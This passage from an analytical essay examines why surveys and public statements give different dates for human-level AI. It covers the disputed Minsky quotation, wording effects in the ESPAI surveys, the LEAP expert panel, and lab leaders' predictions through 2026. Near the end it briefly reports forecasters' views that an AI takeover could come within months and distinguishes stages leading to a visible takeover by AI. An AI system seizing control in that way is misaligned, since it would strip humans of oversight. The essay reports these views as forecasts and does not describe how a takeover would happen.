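| 2070 | 7 | 2035 | 2070 |
| 2100 | 10 | 2050 | 2100 |

The true median is 2050 in every row. When the authors give dates, the recorded median is too early unless the books cover a period long enough to include everyone's date. When they only describe a year, the recorded median is that year, which can be too early, too late or, for books about 2050, correct by luck.

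This resembles selection into speaking because both leave out people with later dates. But here all ten authors have published a book and would give a date if asked, so a collector could check for missing later dates by contacting those who did not mention AI.

### Marvin Minsky in *Life*

Some errors occur before a collector sees the statement. The best-known early prediction of human-level AI, which *Life* attributed to Minsky, was that it would arrive in three to eight years. The prediction appeared in *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. According to Darrach, Minsky spoke "with quiet certitude" of a machine that would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and would then reach genius level within months.

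Minsky wrote a long rebuttal to the article, and Coefficient Giving's study gives several reasons to believe his denial. Bert Raphael, one of the leaders of the robot project, later said that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. He also said the team never demonstrated anything for Darrach, because they were changing computer systems while he was there. The article calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and says the robot could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth, although according to a later history of AI, the robot could barely get down a straight corridor.

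The quotation also doesn't fit what Minsky had said elsewhere. In 1961 he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and in 1967 his time frame was still a generation. If a generation is 25 years, the 1967 prediction points to 1992. Even the latest date in the *Life* range, 1978, is 14 years earlier.

Minsky's later account is less reliable evidence. He recalled agreeing with John McCarthy that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing this view is from 1981. He may have been more optimistic in 1970 than he remembered. Still, his prompt denial and the article's other errors make the quotation too doubtful to use as his prediction.

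Darrach also asked other AI researchers about the forecast. Many thought it "somewhat wishful", and a common reply was "give us 15 years", which points to 1985. The article therefore contains at least two possible dates, 1985 for these researchers and 1978 for Minsky (or 1975 if a coder takes the midpoint of his range). Someone collecting predictions by named people can use only Minsky's. Darrach had in effect carried out a small informal poll, and its answers were later than Minsky's forecast but still much earlier than most of the answers in Michie's poll two years later.

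Later writers kept the early date. Armstrong and Sotala cited the article as an example of a claim that AI was "just around the corner", and Smith (2022), in *Chatbots*, presented the three to eight years as Minsky's prediction.

People can also misrepresent a genuine quotation by omitting its context. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Read alone, this is a prediction of human-level AI by 1980. But in the same passage, Simon described jobs that people would still do, including some manual work and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser thought it unclear whether Simon meant human-level AI.

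Reporters still confuse different kinds of date. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, depicted an AI takeoff in the year its authors considered most likely. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the group complained that several newspapers had compared that year with the median from a newer model, which exaggerated how much later its forecast had moved. Some had also attributed one author's dates to another. The group accepted part of the blame because it had not reported its old medians prominently.

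The year a forecaster considers most likely for AI's arrival can be well before the year by which they think there is a 50% chance it will have arrived. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in each of 2029 and 2030, and smaller chances in each year after that. The most likely year is 2027, but the total chance of arrival does not pass 50% until 2030. A collector who relied on a news story that gave the most likely year would record 2027, while a survey organizer who asked for the 50% year would record 2030.

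The group's forecasts have since changed again. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that in 2027 AI would probably reach the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI.

### The net direction

AI Impacts concludes that public predictions are biased toward early dates, and it estimated the size of the bias from the gap between statements and survey answers. But it measured that gap using minPYs, which can be later than speakers' 50% years. If the coding made statement dates five years too late, and the measured gap was eight years, the other causes would have to account for 13 years.

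Recording errors probably make the predicted dates in statements from before the 1990s too early on balance. Collectors had no way to enter people who called AI impossible, and the supposed speaker of the period's most famous quotation denied saying it. These errors could have enlarged the difference Kaj Sotala saw between the 1972 poll and public statements.

It is unknown whether recording makes the dates earlier or later for the statements since 2000 that AI Impacts used in its 2015 table. Both coding and lost reverse predictions should matter less among AGI and AI researchers, because Kruel had asked most of them for the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AI arriving. They could matter much more among the six "other" speakers, because three entries like the "within 70 years" answers would make up half the group. The 23-year gap for Bainbridge's survey depends on that group.

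Recoding the original statements could narrow the uncertainty. Armstrong asked anyone who tried this to choose their criteria before looking at the data. Researchers could enter Kurzweil's statement as "2029 or earlier" and Kapor's as "after 2029", then estimate a median from both kinds of entry with the methods used in medical studies when some patients outlive the study. They would still have nothing to enter for an author who wrote a book about 2050 without mentioning AI.

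## How much do survey dates depend on the question asked?

Survey dates can move by decades when only the question changes, which is enough to create or hide a ten-year gap. In the 2023 ESPAI, researchers were randomly given different versions of the questions, and the years for a 50% chance ranged from 2040 to 2116. It is harder to tell whether wording produced the gap that AI Impacts reported in 2015, because the surveys in that comparison differed in participants as well as questions.

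### Definitions in the 2015 comparison

AI Impacts lists the exact wording of each survey it used:

| Survey | What had to exist | What people gave | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel, AGI researchers | AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming | 50% year | 2031 |
| Kruel, AI researchers | The same | 50% year | 2062 |
| AGI-09 | AI that passes the Turing test | 50% year | 2040 |
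| FHI | "Human-level machine intelligence" | 50% year | 2050 |
| Klein | AI that surpasses human-level intelligence | A prediction | 2030 to 2050 |
| AI@50 | Computers that can simulate every aspect of human intelligence | A prediction | After 2056 |
| Bainbridge | The computing power and knowledge to build machines functionally equivalent to the human brain | A prediction | 2085 |

Stricter definitions are only loosely associated with later dates. AI@50 and Bainbridge's survey had very broad targets and late medians. AGI-09 had an earlier median and an easier target, the Turing test, which some people think a machine can pass just by holding a normal conversation. But Klein asked when AI would *surpass* human intelligence, which can't happen before AI matches it, and his participants gave a date no later than those at the FHI conference did. Kruel's definition covered only technical work,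 so AI could meet it before reaching human level in everything else, yet the AI researchers he interviewed gave a later date than the participants in the AGI-09, FHI and Klein surveys.

Kruel's two groups answered the same question, but their medians were 31 years apart, so who answers can matter at least as much as the definition. The AI Impacts list includes another example from 2017, when Walsh asked AI experts and non-experts the same questions. The median year for a 50% chance was 2061 among experts and 2039 among non-experts.

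Someone who read Bainbridge's wording literally could have given the year in which people would know how to build such a machine, even if nobody had built one. That should have made the dates earlier, yet this survey had the latest median of all. The late median is more likely due to the survey's participants, few of whom worked in AI, than to its definition.

The surveys also differed in the kind of date they collected. Bainbridge, Klein and the organizers of AI@50 asked when something would happen, and AI Impacts thinks it unclear how people interpret that question. Respondents may give the year by which they think the event is 50% likely to have happened, the single year they consider most likely, or a later year to be safe. These three surveys produced later dates, but they also had some of the most demanding targets and probably the most participants from outside AI, so any of these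 differences could explain the later dates.

Kruel and FHI also told people to assume that no global catastrophe would halt progress, and most versions of Kruel's question added favorable political and economic development. Such conditions make dates earlier. If a person thinks AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 without a catastrophe, and a 20% chance of a catastrophe that stops it first, the overall chance by 2050 is 40%. Public speakers often don't state whether they are making the same assumptions, and if they aren't, the conditions shrink the measured gap.

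### Every task or every occupation

The ESPAI provides much better evidence on wording because its organizers assigned people to questions at random. Some respondents gave dates for HLMI, the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others gave dates for full automation of labor (FAOL), the point when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both definitions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" and excluded advantages that come simply from being human, such as being accepted on a jury.

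Grace and colleagues report these results:

| Survey | HLMI, 50% year | FAOL, 50% year | Difference | HLMI, 10% year | FAOL, 10% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years | 2025 | 2036 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 2029 | 2050 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 2027 | 2037 |

The dates for the two targets should be much closer together. An occupation is either one complicated task or a collection of simpler ones, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. If so, FAOL can't arrive later than HLMI. Respondents were randomly assigned to the two questions, so both groups should have held similar opinions. In 2023 the groups contained 1,714 and 774 people, too many for chance to produce a difference of 69 years.

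Whether researchers seem to have come to expect AI sooner depends on which target they are asked about. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved one year earlier, while the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 28 years later.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the difference, but their 2024 preprint gives several possible explanations. When they tested the questions, they found that people may have been including physical work when they thought about occupations but not tasks. That may explain part of the difference. However, before giving a date for FAOL, respondents named a job they expected to be among the last that machines could do, and the most common answers in 2023 were in computing and mathematics (91 answers) and in science (77). If physical work were the main obstacle, more of them would probably have named manual trades.

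Respondents may also have ignored the instruction about feasibility and given the year when they expected employers to have replaced everyone. This mistake is easy to make, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* contains a similar one. It describes the FAOL estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the question asked only about feasibility.

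The earlier questions could also have affected the answers. People in the FAOL group had just estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, as well as the job they thought would be among the last. After picturing the hardest job to automate, a person will probably give a later date for all jobs. The survey's dates for surgeons and AI researchers were later than its date for HLMI, although a machine that does every task better than human workers could presumably do surgery. This suggests that many people who answered the HLMI question were picturing something narrower than "every task".

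Only the HLMI group had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". This assumption is unlikely to explain most of the difference between the HLMI and FAOL dates. Tom Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reconstructed the published results and estimated that FAOL reaches a 20% chance in 2051. By then, the chance of HLMI assuming no disruption was above 50%. For disruption to account for the whole difference, respondents would have to see at least a 60% chance of a disruption stopping or delaying AI by 2051 (since 40% of 50% is 20%).

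### Asking for a year or a probability

The second ESPAI experiment changed only the form of the answer. In the fixed-probability format, respondents gave the number of years until HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. In the fixed-year format, they gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The 40 was a mistake in the first survey, since the other questions used 50, and the organizers kept it so that results would stay comparable. The organizers randomly assigned each respondent one format for the whole survey.

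Adamczewski lists the median answers from 2023, before any processing:

| Respondents saw | Median answer |
|---|---|
| 10% chance | 5 years |
| 50% chance | 20 years |
| 90% chance | 50 years |
| Within 10 years | 10% |
| Within 20 years | 30% |
| Within 40 years | 50% |

People who were given probabilities and asked for dates gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, or by 2043. People who were given periods and asked for probabilities gave it a 30% chance within the same 20 years, and their median did not reach 50% until 2063. After Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers, the 50% date was 2040 for the first group and 2057 for the second, or 17 and 34 years away.

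The fixed-year format also gave later dates than the fixed-probability format in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and for other milestones. For example, in the fixed-year answers, the median respondent's date for an even chance that machines could replace retail salespeople was 2043. In the fixed-probability format, about 85% of respondents gave that year or an earlier one.

Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. They also haven't established why the formats produce different answers. One possibility is that people without a firm opinion are influenced by the numbers in the question. Asking for the year by which HLMI has a 90% chance of arriving encourages everyone to name one, while people asked for the chance that HLMI will arrive within each of three periods can enter low percentages without thinking about when it will arrive.

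The effect of question format can't explain why surveys gave later dates than speakers in the 2015 comparison. The Kruel, AGI-09 and FHI surveys all used fixed probabilities, the format that produced earlier dates in the ESPAI. If they had used fixed years and the effect had been the same size, their medians would have been later and the reported gap larger.

### From answers to one headline year

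Grace and colleagues calculate the ESPAI's headline dates by fitting a curve to each person's three answers and then averaging the curves. The curves are gamma distributions, whose two adjustable parameters let them match two answers exactly but usually not all three. Adamczewski found that some fits were very poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. He tried other curves, including some that matched all three answers, but the combined results hardly changed.

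Combining the curves by their median instead of their average has more effect. In an invented example, three researchers give AI a 1%, 10% and 90% chance of arriving by 2048, and a 20%, 95% and 100% chance by 2100. The average chance is 34% for 2048 and 72% for 2100, while the median is 10% and 95%. Adamczewski found that medians of the real answers also gave lower chances than averages for earlier years and higher chances for later years. Using medians can change the 10% or 90% year a lot, but in this survey it made little difference to the 50% year for either target.

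Grace and colleagues entered "never" as 100 million years, which makes a simple average of the answers unusable. For a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL), the average wait was about 784,000 years and the median was 70 years.

FAOL dates also depend more on the fitted gamma curves than HLMI dates do. Respondents in the fixed-year format gave the chance of FAOL within 10, 20 and 50 years, and their median answer for 50 years was 10%. For this half of the sample, a typical 50% year therefore comes from extending a curve well beyond 2073, the last year they were asked about. Every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%, even one fitted to the answers of a person who doubts that machines will ever do all jobs.

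Adamczewski changed the headline most by treating HLMI and FAOL as two versions of one question. He combined the answers with equal weight and got a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He argued that readers will remember a single number anyway, and will choose the one they prefer if they have two. He checked 20 papers that cite the 2023 survey and found that seven reported a date for either target. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

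If respondents understood the two questions differently, Adamczewski's combined date of 2073 is not an answer to either one. The date also depends on weighting the questions equally. More than two-thirds of the answers were about HLMI, so counting every answer once would give an earlier year. Adamczewski was only moderately confident that combining the two was an improvement, and he recommended reporting the 20% and 80% years instead of a single date.

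Grace and colleagues tried a third way to estimate a date. They asked people how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance that area had covered in that time, then projected the same rate forward. The median projection was 19 years. Robin Hanson had earlier put similar questions to about ten AI experts, and AI Impacts calculates that their answers implied a wait of more than 200 years in most fields. Hanson's poll was small and informal, so the difference may be weak evidence about the method.

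The 2023 survey therefore supports several dates. The last column shows the gap that each would produce if the median public statement by similar researchers were 2045, an invented figure:

| Result from the 2023 ESPAI | Year | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, fixed probabilities | 2040 | −5 |
| Projection from progress in respondents' own areas | 2042 | −3 |
| HLMI, both formats | 2047 | +2 |
| HLMI, fixed years | 2057 | +12 |
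| HLMI and FAOL, combined by Adamczewski | 2073 | +28 |
| FAOL, both formats | 2116 | +71 |

### Speakers choose their own questions

Survey organizers put a known question to everyone in a group, while a public speaker usually decides what counts as AI and which years to discuss. For example, the 2027 forecast by Lifland and colleagues was for a "Superhuman AI Researcher", a target they defined themselves, and it assumed that nobody would substantially and deliberately slow AI down. Such a system would not need to do surgery or drive a truck, so 2027 is not their predicted date for HLMI.

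The ESPAI's question about the full automation of AI researchers' jobs would be a closer match. But respondents in 2023 expected this automation later than HLMI, so using that question would widen the gap between the two sources.

Public statements and surveys can also give different dates when everyone agrees, because speakers choose which milestone to discuss. Suppose everyone in a field expects AI to pass the Turing test in 2030 and to do every task in 2060. People giving talks may prefer to discuss the Turing test, while a survey organizer asks about every task. If a collector records both as dates for human-level AI, the survey date will be 30 years later. The public statements would give the later date if speakers preferred to discuss superintelligence and the survey were about the Turing test.

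A speaker who says when they expect AI is giving an answer similar to one in the fixed-probability format. The ESPAI headline date for HLMI combines the fixed-probability and fixed-year formats, and it is seven years later than the date from fixed probabilities alone. Comparing the headline date with such statements could therefore produce a gap of about seven years between people with identical views. If an interviewer instead asks how likely AI is by 2035, the question is closer to the fixed-year format, and the gap could shrink or reverse.

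These results also make shading harder to define, because a person may not have one private date for a public statement to depart from. Adamczewski notes that some of the apparent disagreement among respondents may instead reflect unstable opinions. A researcher who would write 2040 in one questionnaire and 2057 in another is not necessarily exaggerating by saying 2040 on a podcast.

Differences in wording could easily produce a gap of a decade, but there is no good evidence that they produced the gap AI Impacts found. In the surveys that used fixed probabilities, the question format would tend to narrow that gap, and nobody has compared the definitions in those surveys with the ones people had in mind when they made public statements. Without matched questions, we can't separate the size of the gap from the effect of wording, and even the gap's direction is uncertain.

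If people who have published dates and colleagues who haven't all answered the ESPAI questions, the wording would no longer differ, but the two groups might still disagree. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, describes forecasters who answered a question with essentially the same definition of HLMI. Half of them expected it by 2030, 17 years earlier than the date from the 2023 ESPAI. The definition can't explain that gap, but the forecasters were not a close match for the ESPAI's researchers. Many were early in their careers, and most saw a substantial risk of extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction.

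## Do surveys and public statements still disagree in 2025 and 2026?

Surveys and public statements still disagree, at least when a survey covers a broad range of experts. Since late 2024, the heads of leading AI companies have mostly given dates for human-level AI between 2026 and 2035, while a panel of experts gave a median of 2050 in spring 2026. But some other recent surveys have medians in the early 2030s, close to the company heads' dates. The size of the gap now seems to depend more on whom a survey includes than on whether people answer in public.

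### The LEAP panel

The most detailed recent comparison between experts and lab leaders is by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. They looked for prominent experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult about AI, and recruited 339:

| Group | Panelists | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and think tank staff | 119 | Organizations such as Brookings and RAND |
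| Computer scientists | 76 | 41 are professors |
| Industry staff | 76 | 20 work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia |
| Economists | 68 | 54 are professors |

The panel also has about 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, most of whom finished in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, nearly three times as long as respondents spent on the 2023 ESPAI.

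The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 of the experts (82%) answered the second survey. The ESPAI's response rate was 15%, but the two rates aren't comparable because the 82% leaves out everyone who declined to join the panel. People with little interest in AI also had more reason to decline the panel than a single questionnaire, because joining meant agreeing to forecast AI repeatedly.

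In the first three waves, superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, and the public expected less progress than either group. For example, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, compared with 10% for the median member of the public. Lab leaders therefore disagreed with the public even more than with the experts.

### Lab leaders' statements and the panel's answers

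The institute compared the panel's 2025 answers with public statements by Anthropic and four lab leaders: Elon Musk of xAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

| Speaker and date | What they predicted | By when | Nearest answer from the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, December 2024 | AI smarter than any single human | End of 2025 ("increasingly likely") | 23% of panelists will choose "rapid progress" in 2030 |
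| Musk, December 2024 | AI smarter than all humans combined | 2030 (about 100% likely) | Same |
| Amodei, January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026 or 2027 | Same |
| Altman, January 2025 | AGI | Probably by January 2029, the end of President Trump's term | Same |
| Hassabis, August 2025 | AI with all human cognitive capabilities | "Maybe" 2030 to 2035 | Same |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI that equals Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | 2027 | 60% chance that AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040 |
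| Amodei, May 2025 | AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% | One to five years | White-collar employment grows 2% by 2030 |
| Musk, August 2025 | AI and robots replace all jobs | 2030 | Same |

Murphy and colleagues say the lab leaders predict human-level or superhuman AI by 2026–2029. But in August 2025 Hassabis said "five to 10 years", possibly at the lower end, which means 2030 at the earliest and falls outside that range.

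The statements about jobs are harder to compare with the panel's answers. The median expert expected white-collar employment to grow, though less than a third as fast as past trends implied, which is far from the replacement of all jobs. But Amodei said only that AI *could* cause high unemployment, and an expert could agree while forecasting 2% growth. Musk made his August 2025 prediction in a reply to another user, whose estimates he called "about right".

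The comparison of Nobel-level AI with a Millennium Prize Problem is also loose. The institute itself said it was somewhat unclear what Amodei's predictions imply for that question.

### The corrected 23%

The panel's answers in the table don't include a date for human-level AI. Murphy and colleagues' evidence that experts expect it later than lab leaders do came mainly from answers to a question about three scenarios for the end of 2030.

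LEAP panelists predicted what percentage of their panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three scenarios as the best match for AI's actual capabilities. On average they expected 28% to choose "slow progress" and 23% "rapid progress", which leaves 49% for the scenario in between. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, but its novels still need heavy rewriting. In the rapid scenario, it can write Pulitzer-worthy novels, do years of research in days or weeks, outcompete any human software engineer and develop new cures for cancer on its own.

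Murphy and colleagues first reported the 23% as the average expert's probability of rapid progress. In a November 2025 forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a critic objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability.

Suppose one expert is certain that 23% of panelists will choose rapid progress in 2030. Another thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both can answer 23%, but only the second thinks a majority might choose rapid progress. The second expert could also answer 0%, the result they consider most likely.

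The institute had corrected its wording by early December 2025. But *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (titotal, 2025) argued that respondents may also have misunderstood the question, because it was long and complex. Anyone who read it as simply asking how likely rapid progress was did give a probability, but nobody knows how many people read it that way. One of the LEAP researchers defended the design, saying that the institute can score a forecast about a vote once the vote takes place, and can therefore reward accuracy.

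The critic had earlier objected that even the slowest scenario describes AI close to AGI. With no option for stagnation, respondents might have assumed substantial progress. If so, the panel's real expectations were even further from the lab leaders'. The LEAP researcher replied that "best match" covers anything slower than the slow scenario, and that some people thought AI had already reached that scenario.

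The critic cited another of the institute's surveys, from 2023, to show how much wording can matter. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they gave odds and saw examples of unlikely events such as being struck by lightning.

Because of these problems, the 23% can't be converted into a gap in years, but it is still evidence of disagreement. If Amodei and Altman are right about their dates, nearly everyone on the panel should choose rapid progress at the end of 2030, so experts who shared their expectations would have predicted far more than 23% of the votes for it.

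### Do people in the AI industry agree with their leaders?

Industry staff on the LEAP panel didn't generally predict faster AI progress than economists did. The institute compared each pair of expert groups on the forecasts that clearly implied more or less AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and about 20 would be expected by chance.

This suggests that working in the AI industry isn't enough to make people share lab leaders' public predictions. If so, the leaders' dates depend on something more specific to them, such as their incentives, their inside information, or the beliefs that led them to run these companies.

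However, the 76 industry panelists are a poor sample of the leaders' own colleagues. Only 20 worked at the five leading companies, and two of those companies, Meta and Nvidia, aren't run by any of the four leaders in the table. Even if all 20 had given earlier dates than the other 56, the group's median would still have been about a third of the way through those 56 answers, counting from the earliest. A difference that size might not have been statistically significant, since only 57 industry panelists answered the second wave.

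There is some evidence that employees of the leading companies share their leaders' expectations. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request for the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow AI development. They wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Another signatory, Shengjia Zhao, added that the companies were "very close" to AI that exceeds even the best people on almost every measure of intelligence.

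But the statement gives no year, and people who thought progress would be slow had little reason to sign. The survey of Anthropic staff by Sacher and colleagues is better evidence, because the 91% who expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 were answering a set question. But one such discovery is a less demanding standard than equaling Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, which Anthropic predicted AI would do by 2027, three years earlier. The staff could have agreed with the survey item and still thought the company's public date was too early.

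### A date from the panel

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel directly about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional from 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much to run as human labor.

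The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, but their median date was 2047. This reverses the order from 2025, when superforecasters expected slightly less progress than the experts did.

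To include the 20% chance that the panel won't agree before 2100, multiply each chance by 0.8:

| By the end of | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the chance in the middle column is 62.5%, because 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. That is halfway between 50% and 75%, so if the chance rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, the date is about 2057. This is only an estimate of what the panel would have said, because it treats the median answers as if they all came from one person. The expert who gave the median probability may not be the one who gave the median date.

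By the same calculation, the median expert gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039, while Altman thought it would probably exist ten years earlier. So the disagreement doesn't come only from comparing an early year when a leader says AGI might arrive with the year by which an expert gives it a 50% chance.

The survey question probably adds some years because it requires most panelists to agree that AGI exists, and people can disagree for a long time about what AI can do. In 2025 some people thought AI had already reached the "slow progress" scenario, which the critic regarded as close to AGI. An expert who expects a system to meet the definition in 2045, and expects most of the panel to take another five years to accept this, should answer 2050. A lab leader could instead date AGI's arrival to the company's first internal test of it.

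The panel's expectations have risen slowly. In both summer 2025 and spring 2026, panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the next wave, in May and June 2026, was about harms.

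### Surveys with earlier dates

Other groups have given much earlier dates in surveys:

| Respondents | When | Target | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 413 entrants in an AI forecasting survey | For 2025 | AI better than humans at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| 111 national security practitioners | Published September 2026 | AGI | 2032 (best guess) |
| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | AGI | 2033 |
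| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |

The first row comes from the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Entrants chose to take part and could put their names on a public leaderboard. Epoch AI describes the survey as tracking something like the worldview of *AI 2027*, in which automated AI research leads to a surge in capabilities. People who found that worldview implausible had less reason to enter.

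*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* polled safety leaders attending a 2026 summit on existential security. A commenter pointed out that people who think AGI is very far away are less likely to become leaders in AI safety. Those who worry about present-day AI but don't expect AGI soon often call themselves AI ethicists, and would be unlikely to attend such a summit.

This explanation works less well for the national security practitioners, whose jobs don't depend on AGI arriving soon. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, the median respondent was 90% confident of AGI by 2040, while the median LEAP expert gave it about a 20% chance by 2039. The practitioners may have had in mind a definition of AGI that is easier to meet, and a "best guess" isn't necessarily the year by which someone thinks AGI is 50% likely. The Institute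 also ran the project with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and that could have affected who took part.

These survey medians span 20 years, or about 27 if the LEAP experts' date is 2057. The 2023 ESPAI's date of 2047 also falls within that range. Groups of survey respondents can therefore differ as much as lab leaders and LEAP experts do. Differences in definitions account for an unknown part of the spread, so this comparison doesn't show that speaking publicly has no effect on dates.

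Surveys of AI researchers in general can help show whether prominent speakers represent their field. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed more than 4,000 researchers because they suspected that a few powerful voices dominated public debate. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% of the respondents saw more benefits than risks in AI and 9% saw more risks. The respondents answered in summer 2024, before the first reasoning models. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (November 2026) reported a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Neither result shows when researchers expect human-level AI, since someone who wants to slow AI down could expect it in 2030 or in 2060.

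### Public statements in late 2026

In November 2026, several prominent forecasters moved their public dates earlier after the AI evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. METR thought most of the acceleration was due to AI itself.

Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, though their methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had previously given a 50% chance that one would arrive before 2029. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

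Mowshowitz (2026) was more cautious in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, but said he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also reported that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months.

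These dates refer to different events. Mowshowitz distinguishes between the arrival of a capability, its effects on the physical world, the point when humans can no longer change course, and a visible takeover by AI.

Skeptics are harder to include in a comparison because some give no usable date. In September 2026, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) argued against the idea that self-improving AI will suddenly take off, but someone who accepts that argument could still expect human-level AI in the 2030s. Naam rarely blogs, and wrote the article only after the blog's owner debated him privately and persuaded him to publish his views. Yann LeCun, a well-known critic of large language models, has said that he expects AGI in "several years", which is too vague to enter as a date.

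### The gap for each target

The table compares recent public statements with the closest survey dates. For LEAP, it gives both the 2050 median and the estimate of 2057.

| Target and speaker | Public date | Survey date | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI better than almost all humans at almost all things (Amodei) | 2027 | 2050–2057 (LEAP) | +23 to +30 |
| AGI (Altman) | 2029 | 2050–2057 (LEAP) | +21 to +28 |
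| AI with all human cognitive capabilities (Hassabis) | 2030–2035 | 2050–2057 (LEAP) | +15 to +27 |
| Automation of all white-collar work (Lifland and colleagues) | Around 2028 | 2050–2057 (LEAP) | About +22 to +29 |
| Superhuman AI researcher (Lifland and colleagues) | 2027 | After 2047 (ESPAI, 2023) | More than +20 |
| Replacement of all jobs (Musk) | 2030 | 2116 (ESPAI, 2023) | +86 |

The last two rows are the least reliable, because the ESPAI answers are three years old and address a different question. Musk was agreeing with a prediction that AI and robots would actually replace workers, while ESPAI respondents only estimated when machines could do every job.

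For AGI and similar targets, the difference is roughly two to three decades. AI Impacts estimated one decade in 2015, but it tried to match speakers with similar respondents. This table compares a few company heads and forecasters with a panel made up mostly of academics and policy staff, and much of the difference could come from comparing such different groups.

Public statements and survey answers can be matched more closely for people concerned with AI safety. Before November 2026, Kokotajlo gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028, and AI that can do all white-collar work would come somewhat later. The safety leaders' median for AGI was 2033, so the gap was probably less than five years. This compares one unusually bullish forecaster with 59 people, and their definitions may differ, but the gap is much smaller than any in the table.

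The survey of Anthropic staff is the closest match to lab leaders' public statements, but its question covered only a single year and a narrower achievement.

The LEAP experts gave their dates about six months before METR's estimate, so they may now expect AGI sooner. Even if their median moved two years earlier, it would still be about two decades later than Altman's date.

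## Which source has been closer to what happened?

In 2025 and 2026, lab leaders' public statements about what AI would soon be able to do were closer to what happened than most survey answers. The leaders tended to predict advances months too early, while many survey respondents predicted them years too late. Survey answers have been more accurate on employment and economic growth. Almost no predictions of human-level AI itself can be scored yet, because nearly all the dates people now give for it are in the future.

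### AI Impacts' advice

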